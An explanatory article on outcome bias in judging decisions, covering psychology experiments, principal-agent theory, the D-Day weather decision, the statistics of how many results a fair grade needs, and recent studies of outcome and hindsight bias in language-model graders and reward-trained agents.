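# Outcome bias in grading strategic decisions

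## What separates a good decision from a good result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher or lower because of its result when the result gives no information about what the decision-maker knew. It can affect any grader, which here means a person or AI model that scores a decision after it has played out. Examples include a board looking back at an acquisition, a minister deciding which adviser to keep, and an engineer who trains a model to negotiate and scores it by the deals it reaches. Economists usually call the grader the principal and the person who decides on the principal's behalf the agent.

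In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to grade a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Chest pain had forced the man to give up work he enjoyed. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have it die from it. The physician had the same information and made the same decision in both versions of the case, but the operation succeeded in one and the man died in the other.

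Comparing expected years of life gives a rough grade for that decision. Without the operation, the man can expect ten more years, in pain. With it, he has a 92% chance of about fifteen, so the expected value of operating, which weights each possible result by its probability, is about 13.8 years. This doesn't settle the matter, since a patient who dreads dying in surgery might reasonably refuse, and Baron and Hershey chose an 8% risk of death because pilot work suggested it would make the choice look difficult. But whether operating is the right decision doesn't depend on how the surgery turns out.

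Decision quality is how good a choice was given the options, probabilities and stakes that the decision-maker knew at the time. Ronald Howard, who coined the term "decision analysis" in 1964, divided every decision into nearly the same three parts (what we can do, what we know, and what we want), according to *The Clarity Test*, a tribute to him by the consultancy SDG. Luck is the part of a result that the decision-maker neither controlled nor could have foreseen. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* holds decision-makers to the information they had or failed to obtain, so a physician who never looked up the death rate can't attribute the death to luck. In the same work's lottery example, a winner deserves congratulations but no credit for foresight, and if anything both winners and losers deserve blame for buying a ticket whose expected value is far below zero.

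### Two biases that are easy to confuse

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know a result to believe it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, had students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal and estimate the probability of four possible endings. In one group of English-speaking students, those who read no ending put a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than those who read none.

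It is less clear how dependable the effect is in that set-up. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. Research in other settings has found hindsight bias many times.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias could each lead a grader to mark the physician down because the patient died. Fischhoff calculated that telling people an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If the same held for the operation, a grader who knew of the death would remember the risk as about 15% instead of 8%, and the expected gain from operating would shrink from 3.8 years to 2.8. This grader reasons properly, but from a wrong number. A grader with outcome bias marks the physician down even while accepting that the risk was 8%.

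Hindsight bias and outcome bias need different precautions. Writing down the odds before the operation protects the estimate from hindsight, but it doesn't prevent outcome bias, because a grader can believe the recorded odds and still be swayed by the death. Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling their subjects the probabilities, and found it in all five experiments. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found it again. In ordinary life nobody holds the probability fixed, so the two biases can add together when someone judges a decision.

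### When a result is fair evidence

A sensible grader can sometimes consider results. Baron and Hershey sort the facts about possible results and their probabilities by who has them. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew, Judge Information is what only the grader knows (in their cases, the result), and Joint Information is what both know. If everything the decision-maker knew is Joint Information, the grader can learn nothing more about the decision from the result and should give it no weight.

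Often, though, the grader can't see what the decision-maker knew. Suppose that half the advisers in a city check their facts and half don't, and that plans from the careful ones fail one time in ten while plans from the careless ones fail four times in ten. A client who knows only that a plan failed should think it 80% likely that the adviser was careless, which is a fair inference rather than a bias. A second client, who has read the adviser's whole file and watched the checks being done, learns nothing more from the failure about whether the adviser was careful. Baron and Hershey make this point with space-shuttle accidents, arguing that a disaster is reasonable first evidence of bad decisions for someone who knows nothing else, and that governments seldom set up inquiries into choices that turned out well. Results deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to hide what they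 knew.

Results are also fair evidence when similar decisions will come up again. A player who draws a red card from a deck whose mix of cards is unknown learns a little about the deck, and should bet a little differently next time. The player would learn nothing from the same draw if the deck were ordinary and well shuffled. Even with the unknown deck, the draw doesn't change how good the earlier bet was when the player made it.

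Researchers have argued over how much this matters. In 1992 Hershey and Baron criticised studies that showed people judging by results but did not establish that this was wrong. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that such judgements are worth studying whether or not they are a bias. That seems reasonable for research, but a grader can't set the question of bias aside, because the same low mark can be a sound inference about one adviser and an error about another, depending on what the grader has already seen.

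Economists reached a very similar rule by studying pay. In their standard model, the principal can't observe what the agent does, conventionally called "effort", and sees only a payoff x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is luck. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to exert himself. Pay that depends on x does, but it also exposes him to luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that risk. The best contract depends on how likely the observed payoff would be under high effort, divided by how likely it would be under low effort. The agent earns a bonus when this ratio is above one and takes a penalty when it is below one, with larger adjustments for stronger evidence.

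The informativeness principle follows from this. As Holmström (2016) puts it in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries additional information about what the agent did. In his example of burglary insurance, a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes. The householder should therefore pay a fixed deductible after any break-in, and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss, whatever its size, because the size of the loss is no evidence of what precautions the householder took.

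Holmström had proved the result in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), where the equivalent case is a farm worker whose crop a natural disaster destroys: the loss is no evidence about the work, so the worker should not answer for it beyond an ordinary sharing of risk. The proof also has a less comfortable side. A signal that is informative at all has some value, however noisy it is, provided it costs nothing to collect and use. Noise is a reason to give a result little weight; only a complete lack of information justifies giving it none. (*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) supplies a modified condition for cases where a mathematical shortcut in the 1979 analysis breaks down.)

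The model concerns pay, which differs somewhat from a grade, but Holmström warns against taking "effort" literally, and the principle applies well enough to advice. In the example of the city with careful and careless advisers, failure is four times as likely from a careless one. Failure should therefore affect an adviser's pay when the client can't see the work, but not when the client has read the whole file.

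### A safe option and a gamble

Suppose an adviser must choose for a client between a safe option that always yields 1 and a gamble that yields 5 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 0.5, half that of the safe option, so it is the worse choice if each unit is worth as much to the client as the last. Yet one time in ten the gamble yields five times as much as the safe option, and a grader who looks only at results will then prefer the adviser who took it. Baron and Hershey used a similar choice, between a sure $20 and a 10% chance of $200, but those options have the same expected value, so a grader could defend either.

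Luck affects an adviser's incentives differently depending on how the client rewards results. A client who pays a fixed share of the proceeds will, over many cases, pay a habitual gambler half as much as a cautious adviser. Luck makes the payments vary but doesn't change which adviser earns more on average. Suppose instead that the client has twenty advisers, ten who play safe and ten who gamble, and gives a single prize for the best result of the year. A successful gamble beats any safe result, and the probability that at least one of the ten gambles succeeds is about 65%, so a gambler wins the prize in most years. The odds and payoffs are the same as before, but the prize makes gambling better for an adviser's career than playing safe.

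The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that learns from rewards. The model attempts a task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program, a person or another model gives each rollout a score, called the reward. If the score depends on what happened after the decision, such as the money a deal brought in, it is an outcome-based reward. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, often the batch's average reward, from each reward to get the rollout's advantage. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make choices from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and choices from rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

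Suppose a batch has four rollouts, two that take the safe option and two that gamble, and one of the gambles wins. The rewards are 1, 1, 5 and 0, with an average of 1.75. The winning gamble has an advantage of +3.25, the losing one −1.75, and each safe choice −0.75, so training on this batch pushes the model away from the safe option, even though it is the better one. This happens in the 19% of batches with two safe choices and two gambles where at least one gamble wins. In the other 81%, both gambles lose, the safe choices score above average, and training pushes the model toward the safe option. Over many batches, training favors the safe option overall, as long as the reward stays proportional to the result.

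### Why strategic decisions are the hard case

Strategic decisions are not repeated often enough for their results to show how good the decisions were. A hospital performs the same operation hundreds of times, so its death rate becomes a useful measure of its care. A government negotiates a particular treaty once and cannot go back to try the other option. The consequences take years to arrive, and by then prices, governments and the other side's intentions have all changed for reasons unrelated to the advice.

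The Normandy landings of June 1944 show how little one result can reveal about the quality of a decision. *D-Day Analyses* (ECMWF, 2014) recounts that on 4 June the three teams of forecasters advising the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, initially split two to one, with the majority predicting weather that would permit a landing on the 6th. Eisenhower went ahead. He also wrote a message to release if the landing failed, in which he took all the blame and described his decision as "based upon the best information available" (*Eisenhower's Two D-Day Messages*, Prologue Magazine, 2004). The landing succeeded, but his description would have been equally accurate if it had failed.

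If Eisenhower had waited, the next suitable tides would have come almost two weeks later. On 17 June the forecasters agreed that the weather would be calm, but a long and destructive storm followed. According to the Met Office's *D-Day*, Stagg later told Eisenhower that the troops would have met the worst Channel weather for 20 years. The invasion succeeded after the forecasters had disagreed, and it would probably have ended in catastrophe if it had relied on their unanimous forecast. A grader judging only by those two results would conclude that commanders do better to act when their experts disagree.

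When someone praised Stagg's work early on 5 June, Stagg wrote in his diary that the man should wait to see how things went, according to the Met Office's *How our weather advice influenced D-Day and Operation Overlord*. That is a reasonable attitude for a forecaster, because forecasts are made every day and a long run of them measures skill. Eisenhower had only one invasion, so its result could not measure his judgment in the same way.

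With a single case, it is hard to say what the odds were. Fischhoff asks who could refute a person who put the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s at 0%, 7% or 98.6%; the absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100%. In the example of the safe option and the gamble, the odds are explicit, but a single result still misleads because the gamble's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1.5, three times the 0.5 difference between the two options' average payoffs. The number of results needed for a fair grade depends on how large the chance variation is compared with the real difference. Statisticians express this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in decision quality. An engineer can get more results by running thousands of rollouts of a simulated negotiation, but those results reflect the odds built into the simulator, and for a treaty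 or an invasion those odds are in dispute.

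## Testing whether graders can set a known result aside

Anyone who relies on graders can test them for outcome bias. The tester writes up everything the decision-maker knew when making one decision, with the probabilities stated, and prepares three versions of the file: one ends with a success, one ends with a failure, and one stops at the moment of the decision. The tester then divides the graders at random into three groups, gives each group one version, and asks everyone to rate the decision. All three groups have the same information about the decision itself, so if the groups are large enough to average out differences between people, the gap between the success and failure ratings is the bias. Comparing those ratings with the ratings from the group that read no result shows whether knowing about a success raises ratings, knowing about a failure lowers them, or both.

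Showing every grader both versions would take fewer people but could hide the bias. A grader who has already rated the operation that succeeded will probably recognise the one that failed, remember the earlier mark and repeat it. The same grader might have shown a large bias after reading only one version, as graders usually do at work.

### Students grading physicians and gamblers

Baron and Hershey accepted that drawback in their first experiment because comparing a person's own ratings makes small effects easier to detect. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable), with 0 meaning that the decision and its opposite were equally good. In seven pairs, the two cases differed only in the result and were placed as far apart in the sequence as possible. On average, decisions scored 0.70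 points higher when they ended well. The physician's decision to go ahead with the bypass operation averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

In 46.4% of the pairs, the student gave both versions the same rating, and many students said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. Without those ties, the average gap would be about 1.3 points. This overstates the bias, since some ties must have come from students who really did ignore the result, but it gives an idea of how much bias the repeated answers could hide. A tie also doesn't prove that the student graded fairly, because a student who read the fatal version first and marked it down could repeat the low rating for the successful version.

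Four of the cases have a right answer, at least for someone who counts only the chance of a cure. A physician must choose a test to tell apart two equally likely diseases, A and B. Surgery for A always works, and surgery for B works one time in three. Test 1 identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B, while Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. The chance of a cure is 59.3% with either test (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.80 × ⅓ for Test 1 and 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.98 × ⅓ for Test 2), so choosing Test 1 deserves a 0. The students' average ratings were −0.07 and −0.22 when the operation succeeded, and −1.30 and −1.35 when it failed. Nearly all of the error came after failures. This evidence is only suggestive, because no group rated the choice without a result, and students may have had other reasons to dislike Test 1.

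Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to have taken results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had rated successes higher than failures. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results. The gaps between their ratings of successes and failures were 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points, which average almost exactly the gap for the whole group.

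One defense of these students is that they may have doubted the file was complete. The physician could have seen something in the patient that the file left out, and the death would then be a hint that he had misjudged it. Baron and Hershey tried several ways to rule out this explanation. When the patient made the decision instead of the physician, the gap fell from 0.80 to 0.48, so suspicion of physicians may explain part of it.

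Their third experiment used cash prizes instead of medical decisions. Forty students rated choices between prizes on a scale from −30 to 30, with a fair roulette wheel deciding the results. When a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200, his choice received an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across all the gambles, ratings were 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss, equivalent to about one point on the first experiment's scale. The ratings also depended on the results of gambles the man had declined. When he took the sure $200, his choice averaged 15.1 if the students learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. An adviser who talks a client out of an investment should therefore expect lower ratings if the investment later does well.

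In the fourth experiment, the physician only recommended the operation and other hospital staff performed it, so a death could not reflect on the physician's surgical skill. Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of students who thought that results should count. The remaining students still rated successful decisions higher, and they predicted that the physicians who made them would be more competent in future, by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. One student who defended using results seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait, writing that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

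The fifth experiment divided 111 students from Baron's own class on thinking and decision making into separate groups. Each student imagined a partner who chose a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 apiece if the next card was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. In two of the groups, the partner drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, but after a red card the unknown deck was the better bet. So the partner who lost both draws had chosen better than the partner who won both. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

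### Larger samples

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, the preregistered replication, Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues gave each of 692 people online a single version of the bypass case. Participants had to answer questions about the death rate and the result correctly before they could rate the decision, so nobody can have overlooked the 8%. Ratings averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.36 points when the physician decided and 0.86 when the patient did, compared with 0.90 and 0.25 for the same cases in 1988. Showing each person only one version probably accounts for part of the increase. The participants and setting also differed, and Aiyer's team advise caution in comparing the two studies' effect sizes.

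Failure also increased disagreement among the graders. The standard deviation of the ratings was 0.81 after a success and 1.47 after a failure, when some people still approved of the decision and others condemned it. With this much variation, a test with 20 graders per version would have a standard error of about 0.38 points for the gap in average ratings, which is small enough to detect a gap of 1.1 but not one half that size.

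Aiyer's team also asked all participants whether results should count, and their answers were very different from those of Baron and Hershey's eight students. Only 44 people said that results definitely or probably should not count, and the average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Most participants, then, were following their own standard when they counted the result, although they answered after rating the decision and may have been justifying what they had just done. The 44 are a better test of whether graders can set a result aside when they want to, and they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Explaining why results shouldn't count might correct a real misunderstanding for most graders, but the 44's ratings suggest that a good part of the gap would remain.

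Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put the bypass case to 2,058 people in the United States as one of some 500 questions in *Twin-2K-500*. The decision's average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when it failed. The gap was slightly smaller when each person rated the same version again about four weeks later. The two versions also differed in the operation's death rate, which was 8% in the version that ended in success and 2% in the one that ended in failure. The operation that failed was the better decision by almost a year of expected life, so a fair grader should have rated it higher. The gap of 0.78 is therefore more likely to understate the bias than to exaggerate it.

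The ratings of the physician's decision in these studies were:

| Graders | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students, each rating both versions (1988) | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 345 people online, one version each (2023) | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| 2,058 US adults, one version each, unequal odds (2025) | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The same 2,058 adults about four weeks later | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

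The studies in the table establish that the result affects the rating. None of them included a group that read no result, so they can't show how much of the gap is undeserved praise and how much is undeserved blame.

### Professionals and records of real decisions

Professional graders know more than students about the decisions they judge, but this may not protect them from outcome bias. Baron and Hershey describe a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about other nurses' lapses, such as leaving a bed railing down. The nurses held the colleague more responsible when the patient fell than when nothing happened. But responsibility is not quite the same as decision quality, and a fall might be fair evidence that the patient had been restless, which a nurse on the ward could have seen. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* cites 2019 medical research by Liaw and colleagues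 suggesting that the bias weakens with seniority.

Records of real decisions avoid the artificial case file, but they bring back the problem of missing information. A basketball coach who changes his line-up after a defeat may have learned something from the game. Lefgren, Platt and Price therefore looked at narrow defeats, since a team that loses by a point has played about as well as one that wins by a point. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports that coaches were still more likely to change strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win. This is closer to the situation of most organisations than the bypass case is, because the bias appeared in what the coaches did next and not in a rating they were asked to give.

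Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, list similar findings from business and politics. Competent chief executives in a bad market are more likely to be penalized than incompetent ones in a good market, and economic conditions outside politicians' control affect whether they win re-election. Voters and company boards have incomplete information, so some of this could be reasonable inference. It is harder to defend when the shock is public and the executive clearly didn't cause it.

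### Remedies that fail, and one that helps somewhat

Brownback and Kuhn's experiment tested whether graders would do better when they had money at stake and could see exactly what the decision-maker had done. A principal could win $6 on the roll of a die and started with one winning number out of six. An agent could buy her up to four more winning numbers at 50 cents each, and the number he bought measured his effort. She saw exactly how many he bought and could then take up to $4 away from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar. Because she already knew his effort, the roll gave her no further information about him.

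When principals saw both the purchases and the roll, each extra number the agent had bought reduced his punishment by 36 cents. A winning roll reduced it by 67 cents, so luck counted for almost as much as two bought numbers. When principals had to decide before the roll came out, each bought number reduced the punishment by 57 cents. Hiding the result stopped luck from affecting the punishment, and it may also have led principals to pay more attention to effort. The evidence for that second benefit is weak, with a p-value of 0.08, or 0.13 after allowing for the fact that Brownback and Kuhn randomised whole sessions rather than individuals. They write in their introduction that punishment is twice as responsive to effort when luck is hidden, but their estimates show an increase of 58%.

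Brownback and Kuhn let some principals decide, once they knew what the agent had bought, whether to see the roll before or after setting the punishment. Nearly 90% looked beforehand when looking was free, and 30% did when it cost 25 cents. These principals adjusted the punishment by only 7 cents for each number bought, a smaller response to effort than in either of the other versions.

Agents understood the bias better than principals did. When agents controlled whether the principal saw the roll before deciding on a punishment, they revealed 85% of winning rolls and 46% of losing ones, and 64% of them were willing to pay to show a win. The punishment was 44 cents lower for a win the agent revealed than for a win the principal hadn't seen. Advisers who choose when to report back can likewise report successes promptly and failures late or never, which gives the client a biased sample of results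 in addition to any bias the client adds.

A principal who takes money from an agent after a losing roll may be acting out of disappointment, or to even out the winnings, rather than grading the agent. Brownback and Kuhn therefore recruited 99 outside judges, who had no stake in the roll and were poorer than both players whatever happened. These judges punished agents 28 cents less after a winning roll, and 20 cents less for each number the agent had bought. Relative to the usual variation in effort, their bias was the same as the principals'. Another 100 outsiders saw one round and could earn a dollar by guessing how many numbers the agent had bought on average over all 13. Their guesses rose by 0.46 for each number bought in that round, and by a further 0.16 if the roll had won. People seem to take luck as a sign of character even when they have seen the conduct, which fits the student's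 remark about physicians who have good luck. Using an independent review panel would not correct this mistaken belief, even though its members have no loss to be disappointed about.

Comparison is more promising. The students who gave equal marks to both versions of a case are some evidence for it, because remembering the other version spoils the experiment but would make grading more consistent in practice. According to *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Sezer and colleagues found in 2016 that drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgement reduced outcome bias. Brownback and Kuhn cite a 1995 experiment by Blount in which results mattered less when people could compare one person's intentions with others'.

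Seeing both results one after the other is apparently not enough to remove the bias. Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions of every case and still favored the successes by 0.70 points. Brownback and Kuhn's outside judges each worked through 16 combinations of effort and luck, so they had many chances to notice that the same effort could end either way, but they were as biased as the principals. Putting the two cases side by side, or making the grader state what the decision-maker was trying to do, may help more, but that is a guess about why the studies differ.

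### Language models told the result

A person who rates both versions of a file remembers the first. The same language model can serve in all three groups if it starts each rating in a fresh session, because it then has no memory of the others. This lets the tester measure its bias without the shrinkage that affected the students.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used separate sessions in this way to look for hindsight bias in judgments about 90 everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In some sessions, the model estimated how likely a consequence was without knowing what had happened. In others, Jhang told the model the consequence and asked for the estimate it would have made from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside.

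With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both its low and its high reasoning setting) overcorrected, giving estimates slightly lower than their own foresight estimates. Without the instruction, the estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher for Sonnet and 0.9 points higher for Flash at its high setting. These shifts are small compared with those of Fischhoff's students. Jhang doesn't identify the cause of the overcorrection, and notes that the models may have seen the situations before, since they come from a public dataset. Still, one sentence of instruction seems to do much to protect a current model's estimate of the odds from hindsight. Earlier models did worse on a different task. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 replication of a study on legal responsibility, in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than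 people.

Jhang tested only for hindsight bias. Nakayashiki's experiment comes closer to testing for outcome bias. An agent had a routine task, two tools, and a log of several hundred earlier runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In the last run, the agent sensibly picked the better tool, and it failed by chance. One more failure hardly changes the record. A tool with 204 successes in 240 runs drops from 85% to 84.6%. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the full log, and the last result, and chose a tool for the next run.

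The 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from the unlucky failure, and 0.4% of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. The log and the reported failure were the same in both cases, so the harm came almost entirely from turning the failure into advice. A lesson from a lucky success with the worse tool did not noticeably raise the models' preference for it.

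Not all of the 11.6% is clear error. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it included a statement that they were. Without that information, a recent failure could reasonably suggest that something had broken. The instructions for writing lessons probably contributed as well. They came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for AI agents that uses one prompt after a success and another after a failure. The failure prompt includes a request for ways to recover. When Nakayashiki used the same prompt for both results and invited the model to answer that nothing needed to change if that was the case, the rate fell to 3.1%. Adding three sentences on judging the decision by what the agent knew at the time lowered the rate from 11.6% to only 7.5%.

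Luck affected the next choice by up to 35 points in six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, and by less than 10 points in the other five, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Yet Flash had reconstructed the earlier odds well in Jhang's experiment. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but one would expect this pattern if hindsight bias and outcome bias are separate faults in models, as they are in people.

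Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied another kind of record a grader might see, past decisions. Three models applied written rules to close-call refund and insurance requests, each presented with three past cases that were near-copies of it. Switching only the recorded decisions on those past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points. For one Steam refund, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from approving in none of six attempts to all six. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same rules, the effect on DeepSeek dropped from 43 points to 9.

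A recorded approval is an earlier judgement, not a consequence of the decision, so following one is not outcome bias in the strict sense. Following precedent can also be proper where the rules leave room for discretion. But the finding is a reason for caution when giving an AI grader old proposals marked "succeeded" or "failed" as examples. Yao and colleagues did not test whether such marks work like recorded approvals. If they do, luck in a few old cases could determine the grade of a new proposal that resembles them.

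None of these experiments compares a current model's ratings of the same decision file when it reports a success, a failure or no result. The closest evidence is a by-product of the survey by Toubia and colleagues, who had GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, answer the bypass question in the character of each participant. These "digital twins" all approved of the operation, with no significant difference between success and failure. They may have graded the decision fairly or deferred to doctors. Deference would fit their answers about a vaccine that carried a risk of its own, which only 4% of them refused, compared with about 45% of the people they were imitating. The answers also don't show how the model would grade the decision when it isn't playing a part.

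This evidence therefore still lacks a direct test of outcome bias in current models. Such a test would not be hard to run, since Nakayashiki's study made almost 124,000 requests to 11 models for $543. The test should use new files, because the bypass operation and the answer psychologists consider correct may well be in a model's training data. The files should also come from the kind of work the model will grade, and include decisions good or bad enough to have a known right answer, so that a model that gives everything the same mark doesn't pass as unbiased.

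## Working out how many results a fair grade needs

A grader with no outcome bias would still have to decide how much weight a record of results deserves. The usual calculation treats each result as the sum of two parts, quality and luck. Quality differs between advisers but stays the same from one decision to the next, while luck changes every time. Let q be the variance of quality across the advisers and l the variance of luck in a single result, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Averaging n independent results leaves q as it was and divides the luck variance by n, so the reliability of the average is:

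reliability = q / (q + l/n) = n·q / (n·q + l)

Suppose advisers' quality has a standard deviation of 5 points on some scale, and luck has a standard deviation of 15. The variances are 25 and 225, so a single result has a reliability of 25/250 = 0.1. Solving the formula for n, the number of results per adviser, gives n = (l/q) × R/(1 − R), where R is the target reliability and l and q are the variances of luck and quality. Here l/q is 9, so a reliability of 0.8 requires 9 × 4 = 36 results per adviser, and 0.9 requires 81.

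Reliability is also the fraction of an adviser's lead that a grader should count as quality. If an adviser's first result is 10 points above the average for the field, the best estimate of that adviser's quality is only 1 point above it. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It applies equally to unlucky advisers, so a first result 10 points below average also counts for only 1 point. The grader should shrink towards the average of the group the adviser came from, which means treating a newcomer from a strong firm differently from a newcomer picked at random.

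| Results per adviser | Reliability | What remains of a 10-point lead | Chance that the better record belongs to the better adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 69% |
| 9 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 75% |
| 36 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 85% |
| 81 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 90% |

The last column assumes that the two advisers are picked at random and that quality and luck both follow bell curves. A minister who sees each adviser handle four negotiations and keeps the one with the better average will keep the worse adviser about three times in ten. Picking the top performer from a large group is even riskier, because the adviser with the best results is often one who gambled.

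In practice the grader has to estimate q and l. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) describes an approach by the investment writer Michael Mauboussin, who compares the spread of actual results with the spread that chance alone would produce. Suppose many advisers each make 100 yes-or-no forecasts and are right about half the time. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 7, the variance is 49, of which luck explains 25 and quality the other 24. A record of 100 forecasts then has a reliability of 24/49, or 0.49, and reaching 0.8 would take about 420 forecasts per adviser. As a check, the grader can split each adviser's record into odd-numbered and even-numbered forecasts and correlate the two halves. The correlation estimates the reliability of a record of 50 forecasts.

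### Telling two advisers apart

Reliability describes a whole field of advisers. A client choosing between two particular advisers needs a different calculation, which starts from the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose one adviser is right 55% of the time and the other 50%. The client wants a test that would wrongly report a difference between equally good advisers only 5% of the time, in either direction, and would detect this real difference 80% of the time. The number of decisions needed from each adviser is roughly

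n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

where 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% target. At one decision a week, that is 30 years of work. The gap enters the formula squared, so an adviser who is right 60% of the time would need only about 385 decisions to stand out from one at 50%. Bigger stakes don't help unless they make the gap larger relative to the luck. The earlier gamble, with half the expected value of the safe option, needs roughly 70 trials before its results reliably look worse. Removing some of the luck from each result before comparing would lower all these numbers.

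People who evaluate AI agents have to do the same calculation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. Each agent's best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Results still varied when the models always picked their most likely next word. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which was common in their data, an engineer needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a real difference of 2 points and about 36 to detect a difference of 1 point.

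Strategic games need more repetition because the opponent's behavior varies too. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models against one another in five games. The share of model pairs that could be told apart stopped rising at about 150 repetitions of each match, whereas question-and-answer benchmarks often need only about five for steady scores. Some pairs remained hard to separate even then, presumably because the models were about equally good. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their forces among several battlefields, nine of the ten models averaged between 49.6 and 50.6 points out of 100. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, the averages ranged from 7.8 to 48.9. The number of repetitions that is enough for one kind of decision can therefore be far too small for another.

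### When decisions share their luck

All these calculations assume that each decision has its own independent luck. Suppose an adviser recommends ten acquisitions in one year, and all ten pay off only if interest rates stay low. A rise in rates would sink most of them together, so the ten results are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to ten. If ρ is the correlation between the luck in any two decisions, n decisions are worth

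n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the ten acquisitions are worth 1.8.

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the evidence a long record provides. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred decisions provide as much evidence as 9.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above ten. In the field where q:l is 1:9, reliability then can't rise above 0.53, however many decisions the adviser makes under the same conditions. To raise it further, the grader needs decisions from other years, markets or countries, where different things can go wrong. A consultancy that cites 200 successful projects from a single economic boom has much less evidence of its skill than 200 independent projects would provide.

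### Measuring the luck share

An engineer training a model in a simulator can measure luck directly, because the simulator can repeat the same circumstances. For one model attempting one task, the luck share is the fraction of the variation in reward that comes from chance in the environment. To estimate it, the engineer takes several draws of the environment, each fixing everything the simulator leaves to chance, and has the model attempt the task several times under each draw. Rewards vary within a draw because the model doesn't give the same answer every time, while the average reward varies between draws mostly because of the environment.

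This made-up table gives the savings, in thousands of dollars, from a model's simulated negotiations with a supplier:

| Draw of the environment | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's warehouse is full | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Another buyer appears | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Supplier is short of cash | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Raw materials become expensive | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

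The model accounts for the variance within each row, which is 1. The four row averages have a variance of 3.33, but the model also contributes to this, since averages of three attempts would have a variance of 1/3 even if the draws made no difference. Subtracting that 1/3 leaves 3 for the environment, so the luck share is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the model negotiates once with a supplier whose warehouse is full and once with a supplier who has another buyer, most of the difference in reward will usually come from the suppliers' situations rather than from how the model negotiated.

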